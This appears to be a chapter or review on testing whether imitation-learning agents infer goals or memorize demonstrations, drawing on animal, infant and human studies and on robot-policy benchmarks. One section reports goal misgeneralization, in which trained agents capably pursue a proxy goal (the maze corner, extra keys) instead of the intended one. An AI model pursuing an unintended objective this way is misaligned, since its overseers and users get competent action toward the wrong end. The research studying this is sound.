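Passing an instruction test shows that the words affect a policy's actions, but the policy could still be following a rule that maps cues to actions.

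### When the outcome loses its value

Psychologists have long used a test in which the scene and available actions stay the same but the outcome becomes less desirable. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an influential version in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the lever pellets and others after eating the free ones. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the lever pellets pressed less than the others.

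The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn from the test itself that pressing now produced something unpleasant. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad. A rat that had only a habit of pressing would have continued. The rats that were ill after eating the free pellets served as a control, because illness in general might have made a rat press less.

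The test does not transfer directly to an imitation learner, because a cloned policy never receives the outcome. The learner can still learn about the expert's preference. Suppose the original demonstrations all show a grid with an apple and a pear, and the expert always goes to the apple. The experimenter then records the expert in a different room, where it now avoids apples and takes pears. The learner gets these new recordings and returns to the original grid. An inverse planner should go to the pear on its first attempt, while a memorizer should go to the apple, because the expert does so in every recording from that grid.

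If the learner can take earlier events as input, the experimenter can show it the new recordings just before the test without changing its parameters. Otherwise, the experimenter has to train it further on those recordings. Further training produces a new policy, so the action can change even if the test input is exactly the same as before.

Further training can also change behavior in ways unrelated to the apple. The experimenter can check for this with an equivalent of the free pellets, by training a second copy of the learner on recordings in which the expert avoids bananas and confirming that this copy still goes to the apple in the original grid. In a test without feedback, the expert never acts in the test grid after its preference changes, the learner is not trained between trials, and it starts each trial with no memory of the last one.

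The original demonstrations should include changes of preference between other pairs of fruit. If the expert's preferences never changed in training, the learner would have no reason to treat them as changeable, and a failure would be hard to interpret. A success would show that the learner carries a preference over from one room to another, though in an open grid it could do this with a rule such as "step toward whatever the expert took last".

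### Keys and Chests

An outcome can also lose its value because there is too much of it. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues used alongside CoinRun, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

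These agents learned from reward, but the same ambiguity would arise in cloning an expert's policy. An expert in the training mazes fetches every key it can, so its actions fit the goal "collect keys" almost as well as the goal "open chests".

The experiment changed the ratio across whole mazes, but a matched pair of scenes could isolate the effect on a single decision. Suppose an agent holding two keys is in a corridor, with a third key one step to its left and all the remaining chests to its right. If three chests remain, the quickest way to open them all is to get the third key first, because coming back for it would take longer. If two remain, the agent should go right. The scenes differ only in whether there is an extra chest at the far end of the corridor, and an agent that values keys for themselves would go left in both.

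### When the last action and the inferred goal disagree

When the demonstrator's goal is hidden, an earlier event can change which action is best while the scene stays the same. Copying the demonstrator and inferring its goal usually lead to the same choice, so the experimenter has to design trials in which they lead to different ones.

In *What do you focus on?*, a study of people from childhood to old age, an actor might put a figure in a toy boat and take it to a bed. The experimenter can then swap the positions, so the participant must choose between copying the means (the boat) and copying the outcome (the bed).

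Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, designed a task that repeatedly creates this conflict. They use "imitation" for repeating the demonstrator's recent actions and "emulation" for inferring the demonstrator's goal and acting on it. Participants watched another person choose between slot machines that paid out green, blue or red tokens. Only one color was valuable at any time. The demonstrator knew which one it was. Participants didn't, but they knew it would change occasionally. Colors on each machine showed its chances of producing each token. Participants watched on two thirds of the trials and played on the rest. On each trial, one of the three machines was unavailable, and which one varied.

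Here is an example using the study's easier set of probabilities:

| Machine | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

With C unavailable, the demonstrator chooses A over B. Only someone who wanted green would do that, since B is better for both blue and red. Next, A is unavailable, and the demonstrator chooses C over B because C is more likely to produce green. The participant then has to choose between A and C. A participant who repeats the demonstrator's last action will choose C, while one who acts on the inferred goal will choose A.

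Participants saw which token the demonstrator received but not what it was worth, so they couldn't simply copy whatever had paid off.

Thirty people took part in the first study and another thirty in a replication, for which the researchers preregistered their models and analysis. In both studies, the demonstrator's past actions and the inferred token each helped predict what participants chose. The researchers then compared nine models of how participants chose. The table gives the percentage of choices that four of these models predicted correctly for people whose data had not been used to fit the model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

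| Model | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the token shown at the end | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Mixture that favors the more reliable strategy | 76.5% | 74.9% |

The mixture estimates how reliable each strategy's predictions currently are and gives more weight to the more reliable one. The researchers tested this by making each strategy harder in turn. Imitation was harder when the valuable color changed five times in a block of 30 trials instead of once, because the demonstrator's past actions became a worse guide. Emulation was harder when the machines' probabilities were 50, 30 and 20 percent instead of 75, 20 and 5, because it was less clear which machine served the goal. The estimated weight on emulation averaged 0.60 when imitation was hard and emulation easy, and 0.47 in the opposite case. In the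 replication, the figures were 0.55 and 0.43. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), concludes that people shift toward the more reliable strategy.

The mixture has a modest advantage of three to five percentage points over imitation alone. The participants also knew that the demonstrator was pursuing a valuable token and acting optimally, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have looked for a goal without that information.

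An experimenter could give a trained network the same task and measure how well each strategy explains its choices. The network might use a mix of strategies that varies with the conditions, as people did. The same network might look like a copier if tested only with stable blocks and ambiguous machines, and like a goal inferrer if tested with frequent changes and clear machines.

### The same demonstrated act under different constraints

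Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király also varied an earlier event in the 2002 light-box study described above. When the adult's hands had been free, 69 percent of the infants copied the head press, compared with 21 percent when she had been holding a blanket around herself. All the infants also used their hands.

Inverse planning explains this result well, but the two demonstrations differed in more than the constraint, and other researchers proposed simpler explanations based on those differences.

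Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants copy an act when the adult's posture matches the one they would need themselves, an explanation based on motor resonance. To perform this act, an infant leans forward with both hands on the table for support. In the earlier conditions, the adult's hands were on the table only when they were free. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes new conditions that separated posture from constraint. In one, the adult held her free hands in the air, and in another, she rested each hand on a ball on the table. The paper reports that infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, with or without the balls. The result with hands in the air is harder for inverse planning to explain, because the adult could easily have used her hands. The result with the balls is less clear, since an infant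 may not regard hands resting on balls as fully occupied.

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suggested that the blanket distracted the infants from the head press. They repeated the original conditions and added two. In one, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during five minutes of play, so the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but there were two red smiley faces on the table.

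| Demonstration | Infants who copied the head press |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, already familiar | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with smiley faces | 8 of 15 |

The familiar-blanket condition is the most informative. The adult's hands were just as occupied, so inverse planning predicts little copying, and her posture didn't match the infants', so motor resonance also predicts little. Yet the infants copied her as often as when her hands were free. The smiley-face condition is weaker evidence because its result did not differ significantly from either original condition.

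Király, Csibra and Gergely, two of whom worked on the original study, replied with a revised theory in *Beyond rational imitation*. They argue that infants treat a demonstration as a lesson when the adult addresses them directly. They repeated the experiment with 69 infants. The adult made eye contact with some infants and called them by name, but performed the act for the others without interacting with them. Imitation differed between the free-hands and occupied-hands demonstrations only when the adult addressed the infant. Her posture and the blanket were the same whether or not she did so, so neither motor resonance nor distraction easily explains why the difference disappeared.

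They also found that infants rarely copied the exact movement. Of 28 who attempted the head press, only three touched the light with their foreheads, and others used their mouths, noses or cheeks. This suggests the infants had learned to touch the light with their heads rather than to make a particular motion. But the experiment had no condition with a familiar blanket, so it doesn't explain Beisert and colleagues' most informative result.

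Király and colleagues also call the explanation, as originally stated, "un-falsifiable" because it counted both copying and not copying as evidence that infants reason about efficiency. Several teams have reproduced the basic difference between the free-hands and occupied-hands conditions, but they still disagree about its cause.

An experimenter can build a cleaner version for an imitation learner from two recordings in which a demonstrator takes the same roundabout path to the apple. In one, a wall blocks the direct path. In the other, a wall of the same size stands out of the way. The learner then starts in a grid with no walls. After the first recording, an inverse planner should go straight to the apple, because the wall explains the detour. After the second, it should at least consider that the demonstrator wanted to pass through some cell along the way. Both recordings contain a wall,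 so the mere presence of one can't explain a difference in the learner's behavior.

### Building a pair in chess and in a maze

In chess, moving one pawn by one square can change the best move. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a bishop on a1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White should move the rook to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns trap the king. If the h7 pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, and White should capture the bishop with the rook. A policy that applies the usual mating pattern without checking the escape square will play the same move in both positions. The Horde games described earlier differ from ordinary chess in both the goal and nearly the whole board, so they do not form such a pair with it.

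To build many pairs, an experimenter can start with a position, make every small legal change, and use a chess engine to find which changes alter the best move. The experimenter should keep only pairs in which the best move is much better than the alternatives, so that a sensible second choice doesn't count as a mistake.

The two mazes below use the same five-by-five grid as before. The agent starts at S, the apple is at A, and # marks a wall. Cell x is open in the first maze and blocked in the second.

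```
row 5   .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  x
row 3   S  #  #  #  A
row 2   .  .  .  #  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .
```

When x is open, the upper route takes six steps and the lower route takes eight, so the best first step is up. When x is blocked, the agent can reach the apple only from below, so the best first step is down. Only one of the 25 cells has changed, on the other side of the grid from the agent.

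Two controls use the same starting layout. One blocks the corner cell above x, which changes just as much of the picture but leaves the upper route open. The other blocks the whole top row, a much larger change that still doesn't affect the route. If the original layout was in the training data, the predictions for the first move are:

| Layout | Cells changed | Planner | Recall of the original layout | Cue rule: toward the apple, up if blocked |
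|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | up | up | up |
| x blocked | 1 | down | up | up |
| Corner blocked | 1 | up | up | up |
| Top row blocked | 5 | up | up, unless another record is closer | up |

A learner that goes up in all four layouts has ignored the one wall that changes the best action. If it goes down whenever a new wall appears, it is reacting to the wall being new, which will show up in the controls. For the test to be fair, the training data must include many other layouts in which walls block the way, but those similar to the blocked layout should not give away the answer.

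The scoring also has to allow for a noisy planner's errors. With $\beta = 2$, the planner takes the best first step in each layout with probability 0.78, so it gets both layouts right only about 60 percent of the time. Its errors are usually bumps into the wall or the outer edge. If the experimenter ignores bumps and scores the first move that takes the agent to a new cell, the figure rises to about 96 percent.

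Like Test B, this pair cannot separate the apple planner from the old-cell planner. A second pair can separate them by keeping the walls fixed and swapping the apple with a pear at (1,1), below the agent. The apple planner should then go down, while the old-cell planner should still go up.

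## Comparing the learner with an explicit memorizer

An experimenter can work out a memorizer's moves by hand when it has stored only one layout, as in the mazes above. With thousands of recorded situations, working them out by hand is impractical, and guessing them may give the wrong answer, since some versions of recall get around the wall in Test B without any goal. The experimenter can instead build a memorizer, give it the learner's training data and run both on the same trials.

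A learner's success rate is hard to interpret without an explicit memorizer's rate on the same scenes. If a learner succeeds in 90 percent of new scenes but a program that replays recorded actions does too, most of those scenes didn't require more than recall. A learner that succeeds in only 30 percent may still have learned something beyond recall if the program never succeeds.

### Building a lookup baseline

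A lookup baseline is a working version of the nearest-neighbor recall described earlier. It follows these steps:

1. Convert every recorded situation into a list of numbers, its encoding, and store it with the action the expert took.
2. Convert the current situation into an encoding in the same way.
3. Find the stored encoding closest to the current one.
4. Carry out the action stored with it, or the short sequence of actions that began there, and return to step 2.

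The encoding determines which states count as similar. It can be the raw pixels, the agent's position or the output of a trained network. Lookup baselines take little compute, so an experimenter can choose several encodings in advance and test them all.

A memorizer that uses a trained encoder can succeed through planning inside the encoder rather than memorization. For example, if the encoder had learned to represent each maze by its best first step, the nearest recorded maze would always supply the right move. Training the encoder without the expert's actions makes this much less likely.

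The experimenter should compare individual choices as well as success rates. Suppose the baseline makes a wrong move in each of 100 trials, and the learner makes a wrong move in 40 of them. If there are four possible moves and the learner's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, about 13 of the 40 would match the baseline's. If 36 match, the learner was probably recalling memorized moves in most of those 40 trials. This baseline can't explain the learner's correct moves in the other 60 trials, although a memorizer with a better encoding might.

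Real errors are rarely spread evenly, as with the noisy planner's bumps in Test B. The experimenter can run a noisy planner on the same trials and count how often its errors match the baseline's. This gives a base rate like the one for agents that couldn't see the coin.

### Thirty cups

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues compared a lookup baseline with a diffusion policy, a type of imitation learner for robot arms. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and uses camera images to guide it as it removes the noise step by step, until the robot can carry the sequence out. Such policies typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Developers usually keep training them long after the loss on held-out data has started to rise, which in most of machine learning suggests a model will do badly on new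 inputs. He, Liu and colleagues proposed that diffusion policies work well because they memorize.

The researchers trained an imitation learner to grasp a cup from 30 positions. The positions were spread evenly over the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. Each had one demonstration, so there was only one movement to recall for each position. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist supplied the images.

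The researchers then placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and took it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests, they left the cup at a training position and added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

To measure how closely the policy repeated a recorded movement, they defined a similarity score:

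$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau, \tau_1)}{s(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the policy's movement, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training movements. The distance $s$ between two movements is the average distance between their matching points. If the policy's movement is 1 cm from the closest training movement, and the two training movements are 10 cm apart, the score is 0.9. A movement halfway between the two training movements scores 0.5, and an exact repetition of one scores 1.

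In every kind of test, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training movement. When the cup was between training positions, the policy's movement closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations. If movements differ in proportion to cup positions, a policy that reached for the cup itself would have scored only about 0.3 with the cup at the center of a square of four training positions. Even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a movement from its training data, and it seemed to default to the same one or two movements for unfamiliar images.

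Cups placed between training positions provide the best evidence of recall. When the cup is at a training position, the recorded movement is correct, so a score near 1 is consistent with both recall and goal inference. The same is true of many tests with a changed scene, because a policy that found the cup and ignored the hammer would make the same movement as before.

Even a score of 0.5 for a cup halfway between two positions would not have shown planning, because a policy that averages nearby demonstrations would also move halfway. The score can show that a policy repeats single demonstrations, but it can't distinguish a policy that plans from one that interpolates.

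The score also does not measure whether the movement worked. He and colleagues make no claim about how effective the recalled movements were, and a nearby reach may still grasp the cup if the gripper is wide enough. The score's value depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. If the two training movements were only 2 cm apart, the same 1 cm difference would give 0.5 instead of 0.9.

### How the lookup policy performed

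He and colleagues then built a lookup policy, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). For its encoder, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further to give similar encodings to two altered copies of the same recorded moment and different encodings to different moments. This training didn't use the expert's actions, so the encoder is unlikely to have learned to plan. If no stored moment is similar enough to the current one, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot switches to a safe fallback.

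They also tested a simpler lookup policy that compares raw pixels. The middle column of the table gives the success rates on the real robot with the cup at training positions.

| Policy | Success at training positions | Time to compute a movement |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel lookup | 63.3% | 0.09 seconds |
| ALT | 100% | 0.009 seconds |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 seconds |

ALT was about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with the policy's 5.3 gigabytes. In seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position, the diffusion policy chose the correct recorded movement five times and a wrong one twice. ALT also chose correctly five times and flagged the other two scenes as unfamiliar.

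The tie at 100 percent shows that the arm can do this task at the training positions by recall alone. It doesn't show that the diffusion policy uses recall, because a planner would also have succeeded.

The diffusion policy beat the pixel lookup by 37 percentage points. If He and colleagues had built only that lookup, this lead would have looked like evidence of something beyond recall. But ALT, which uses a better encoding, closed the gap. Beating a lookup baseline therefore rules out only recall that uses the baseline's encoding.

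### Whether more demonstrations would change the result

These results come from one task and 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues say it is uncertain whether ALT would perform as well with a larger dataset. The diffusion policy may also behave differently with more data. To illustrate this, they trained small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters mostly reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them but traced the whole star when it had 100,000. They suggest that diffusion policies may likewise begin to generalize with much larger datasets, though in 2025 they thought this was beyond the state of the art.

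In similar experiments with other shapes, the network could interpolate between training points that were close together. The robot may therefore have repeated single demonstrations because the cup positions were too far apart. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of positions would test this. The policy also matters, since pi0.5 corrected its reach for shifted objects, which exact replay would not do.

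He and colleagues also argue that a diffusion policy has to overfit its training data to work. They held out a third of the demonstrations and found that when the policy's loss on these was lowest, it still couldn't accurately reproduce the movements it was being trained on. But this was only about 650 steps into training, so the policy may just have needed more training. The result is consistent with memorization, but it is weaker evidence than the results with cups placed between training positions.

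### Benchmarks that a recording can pass

A memorizer can score well on some popular imitation learning benchmarks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. Each step subtracts a point, and the benchmark counts as solved at an average score of −110 or better. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded the expert's actions in one episode and replayed them in 100 new episodes, ignoring the car's position and speed. The replays averaged −104.87. The same method gave results comparable to the expert's in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

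MountainCar's starting states vary very little. Gavenski and Rodrigues generated 100,000 new ones and found that their average distance from the training data was about 0.002, measured as the sum of the differences in position and speed.

A lookup baseline was tested on Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. At each step, the program found the recorded state closest to the current one and repeated the action the expert had taken there. It scored 3530 on average, compared with 3536 for the expert. The six-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, 16 for the lookup and 10 for the expert.

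An experimenter can check whether a benchmark leaves room for a learner to do better than recall. One way is to measure how much of the gap between the lookup baseline and the best available policy the learner closes:

$$G = \frac{\text{learner's score} - \text{lookup score}}{\text{best available score} - \text{lookup score}}$$

A value of 0 means the learner does no better than the lookup, and 1 means it does as well as the best policy. On Hopper, with the expert as the best policy, a learner scoring 3520 would get −1.7 and one scoring 3540 would get 1.7. Both scores are within ordinary variation, so Hopper can't show whether a learner does better than the lookup.

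Matching the expert on Hopper or MountainCar therefore isn't evidence of goal inference, or even of much generalization. It isn't evidence of memorization either, because a good planner would also score highly. These benchmarks can still show whether a method learns to control the robot or car at all.

Labyrinth's mazes vary much more between training and test. Running the same nearest-state lookup there would help explain the best clone's 53 percent success rate. If the lookup solved nearly as many test mazes, recall could account for most of the clone's success.

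### Simple rivals in studies of people

Psychologists who study how people infer goals also need alternative models to compare with inverse planning. In the 2009 maze study, Baker and colleagues compared three planning models with a heuristic that considers only the agent's latest step. The first planning model assumed one fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change, and the third allowed a stop on the way to the goal.

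In the first experiment, described earlier, people rated an agent's possible goals while it was partway along its path. In the second, 16 people watched a longer path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an agent complete one or more paths, then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go straight to its goal or take a detour.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. The researchers fitted each model on some trials and calculated the correlations on others.

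| Model | Goal during the path | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well overall as the best planning model. Its largest errors all came from trials in which the wall had a gap and the agent's latest steps fit goals A and B equally well. If the agent had passed up the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the heuristic's ratings for the two were about equal. An average over all trials can hide such a difference, so an experimenter should also report diagnostic trials separately.

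The heuristic also relied partly on planning. Baker and colleagues built it from the changing-goal model by letting the goal change freely after every step. It still used that model's calculation of efficient routes, including routes around walls, to infer which goal a step served. A cue rule that used only straight-line direction might have fitted people's ratings less well.

The third experiment is closest to a test of imitation, because people had to apply what they had learned about the agent to a new starting point. The heuristic did poorly, but so did two of the planning models. The fixed-goal model always predicted that the agent would go straight to its final goal. The changing-goal model treated earlier detours as arbitrary changes of goal and predicted more detours. An inverse planner can make bad predictions if its set of possible goals doesn't include the real one.

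*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a more elaborate planning model against a cue-based alternative. In one scenario, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted a Mexican truck, which does not appear in the scene, and had expected to find it behind the building.

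Sixteen people rated the student's preferences and initial beliefs in scenarios like this. In a second experiment, 176 people were asked to infer the locations of three food carts from the path of someone who could see them. The full model assumed that the walker plans efficiently and updates its beliefs as new places come into view. Two simplified versions each dropped one of the full model's assumptions, and a cue model used weighted measures of movement toward each place.

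| Model | Preferences | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking has no cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue model matched the full model on beliefs, but most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each. It therefore captured one broad difference between the ratings and missed finer ones. A correlation can be high despite this, so an experimenter should also plot a model's predictions against the actual choices.

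The cue model also needed new weights for each experiment, ten for the first and 48 for the second. With that many weights, a cue model may fit one set of trials well without explaining how people make these judgments in general. However, the preference and belief results leave out five of the 78 scenarios because the path made no sense for a rational walker, and this exclusion may have favored the planning models.

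Planning models have also done better than cue-based ones in other tasks. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) reports this for judgments of whether one agent is helping or hindering another. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* reports that a model that reconstructs an unseen person's actions from the traces they left outperformed a simple cue-based account.

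The cue-based models in these studies were simple, so their failure doesn't show that a more capable one would fail too. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues suggest that a deep network could learn to approximate their planning model's inferences in a single pass. Like a cue-based model, it would go directly from movements to judgments, but it could match the planning model much more closely. Experimenters testing an imitation learner should therefore improve a cue rule that fails, for example by adding "go up if something is in the way", and then compare the improved rule with the learner on new trials.

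## Confounds and the controls for them

A confound is anything about a diagnostic trial, other than whether the learner inferred the goal, that could explain the result. Some confounds cause a learner that inferred the goal correctly to fail and look like a memorizer, while others let a learner pass without using a goal.

### Scenes that are hard to perceive

A learner that doesn't recognize a changed scene may fall back on a familiar movement, as the diffusion policy did when He and colleagues showed it a picture of a cat. That looks like memorization, but the learner might have acted correctly if it had recognized the scene.

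Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how much harm a new appearance can do. They took the LIBERO robot tasks and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the position of the camera that films the scene from outside, or the angles of the arm's joints at the start. These are some of the success rates in the 2025 preprint by Fei and colleagues:

| Policy | Original | New camera position | New arm position | New lighting | New background |
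|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| pi0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| pi0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

Moving the outside camera changes the image but not the objects, the instruction, the arm or the best movement, yet pi0's success fell from 94 to 16 percent. OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a wrist camera, whose view doesn't change when the outside camera moves. Both results suggest the policies had trouble processing the new image. A policy that had inferred the goal could have this trouble, and so could one that chose actions by comparing images with memorized ones, so the drop doesn't favor either explanation.

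Changing the arm's starting position changes the movement needed to achieve the same goal. *LIBERO-Plus* has many such cases, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) points out that similar intentions may then require very different actions. A policy can fail here because it cannot work out the new movement, whether or not it has inferred the goal.

Some of the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* are large, although its abstract calls them modest. According to the supplement, the camera can be up to twice as far from the scene as usual, or circle it within a cone of up to 75 degrees.

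Policies also differ in which changes they can handle. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 95 percent of tasks with new lighting, 66 percent with new camera positions and 61 percent with new arm positions. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96 percent with new arm positions but only 61 percent with new camera positions. A third policy, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reached 67 percent with new object layouts and 10 percent with new camera positions. Anyone who tested the third policy on new layouts filmed from a new angle would learn almost nothing about how it handles layouts.

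As with the maze pair above, the control for perception is a second set of scenes that look just as unfamiliar but have the same best action as the originals. Suppose a learner succeeds in 95 percent of the original scenes, 70 percent of these control scenes, and 65 percent of the scenes in which the best action changed. Unfamiliarity alone could explain 25 of the 30 percentage points lost when the best action changed. If the learner had succeeded in only 15 percent of those scenes, unfamiliarity would leave 55 of the 80 lost points unexplained.

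Fei and colleagues come close to this design in one of their layout experiments. They either added unfamiliar objects to the scene, which left the best action much the same, or moved the target. The extra objects barely reduced success for pi0, pi0-FAST and three other models, while moving the target reduced it considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized positions. That agrees with the moved-goal experiments described earlier, but this benchmark can also change the target's height and tilt, which may make it harder to grasp.

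The diagnostic and control scenes also have to be selected in the same way. *LIBERO-Plus* began with 14,000 candidate tasks and kept 10,030, removing those that all or most of its baseline models could solve. Filtering only the diagnostic scenes this way would make the performance gap between the two sets too large.

Another option is to make perception easier, as the stronger image encoder did for the Labyrinth clone.

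### Knowing the goal but being unable to reach it

A learner has a capability failure when it can't act competently toward any goal, and a goal failure when it competently pursues the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit a similar distinction to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called it a benign failure when a system behaves incapably in a new situation and a malign failure when it capably pursues an unintended objective.

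Their study compared ways of training agents from rewards, using the mouse and cheese mazes described earlier and two other tasks. The standard method draws training levels from a fixed mix. Minimax-regret training looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains it on those. The shortfall of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$ is its regret:

$$G(\pi; \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\text{true}}(\pi'; \ell) - V^{\text{true}}(\pi; \ell)$$

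If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so training includes more of those levels.

High regret shows that an agent did badly, but not why. The researchers therefore made two checks before attributing high regret to a goal failure. First, they tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal also achieves the true one, to see whether the agents could still find their way. Second, they scored the agents' behavior on distinguishing levels according to the proxy goal. In the corner task, for example, a mouse got a point the first time it reached the corner, wherever the cheese was. They never used this score in training.

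In both cheese tasks, every training method produced agents that did well on the non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels, the agents that did badly at the true goal tended to do well at the proxy. These agents could navigate to the corner, so incompetence is a poor explanation for missing the cheese.

The third task was a version of Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is hard to define, so the researchers measured how many keys an agent carried on average. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably collecting too many. Agents trained only on these levels did not score well on levels with three keys and ten chests. This looks like a capability failure, since they had never trained with so few keys.

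These checks help only if the experimenter has thought of the right proxy. A learner that does well on levels that don't distinguish the two goals, but scores low on both goals on levels that do, may find the new levels too difficult or may be pursuing a third goal. The proxy score also can't separate a planner from a memorizer if the old route still works, as in Test A. This matters less in the mouse's mazes, where the walls were in different places each time.

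Some levels may be impossible to solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each free cell a 25 percent chance of being a wall, which sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. They also wrote a program that calculated the shortest route in each level. Given the true goal and layout, a program like this can serve as a planner oracle, which identifies the best action and shows whether the test can be passed.

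An experimenter can rule out failed goal inference as the cause of a cloned policy's error by giving the policy the goal as an input. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) studied such policies in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. Suppose one demonstration goes from A to B, another goes from C to D, and their routes cross. A policy trained on both has examples of every part of a trip from A to D, but such policies often fail to make the whole trip, even when given D as the goal. The researchers attribute this partly to how cloned policies represent states. Adding a training objective that gave similar representations to states along the same route improved the results.

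If a learner succeeds once it is told the goal, it probably failed earlier because it didn't know the goal. If it still fails, the test hasn't shown whether it could have inferred the goal by itself. Fang and colleagues ran a similar check. They removed the old task's object, and pi0.5 could then do many of the tasks it had been failing.

### Small errors that add up

A cloned policy's small errors can lead it into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes more errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls this mismatch between training and use one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies.

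The problem can affect a diagnostic trial even if errors don't become more frequent. Suppose a learner makes the planner's choice 97 percent of the time at each step, and any mistake ruins the trial. It will complete a familiar 10-step route in 74 percent of trials, but a 20-step detour in only 54 percent. The experimenter might conclude from this 20-point drop that the learner had memorized the familiar route, even though it chose equally well at every step of both routes.

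The experimenter can avoid this by placing the learner in a chosen state, recording a single choice and then resetting the trial. This works best in states where the planner oracle finds one action clearly better than the rest. Many robot policies output a short sequence of movements at once, and for these the experimenter can record where the first sequence is heading.

Scoring single choices can also overstate a learner's ability. If every test state comes from the expert's recordings, the learner never has to recover from an error, and the recent past in its input is always the expert's. A policy can choose almost perfectly in such states and still be useless when it has to act for itself, as the copycat policies below show.

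### Passing without using the goal

A moved goal may lie on the learner's usual route. Suppose the position memorizer from the apple grid starts in a random cell in the left column, and the experimenter moves the apple to a random cell other than the start and the old location. The memorizer walks right and then up or down, as before, and passes through the apple's new cell 18 percent of the time. If walking over the apple counts as success, the memorizer will seem to have found it in those trials.

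The experimenter can place the apple off the agent's usual route to the corner, or subtract a base rate for accidental successes, as Langosco and colleagues did using agents that couldn't see the coin. Mapping where the successes occur also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the maze and starting position fixed, tried the cheese in 122 places, and mapped the agent's average score for each. If the successes on such a map lie mostly along the way to the corner, they are probably accidents.

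A learner can also find a goal by searching for it. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated how to solve 200 maze levels. Some saw the whole maze, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore. The learners always saw the whole maze. Those that copied the explorers did better in new mazes. The researchers attribute this to exploration depending less on the details of a particular maze than a direct route does.

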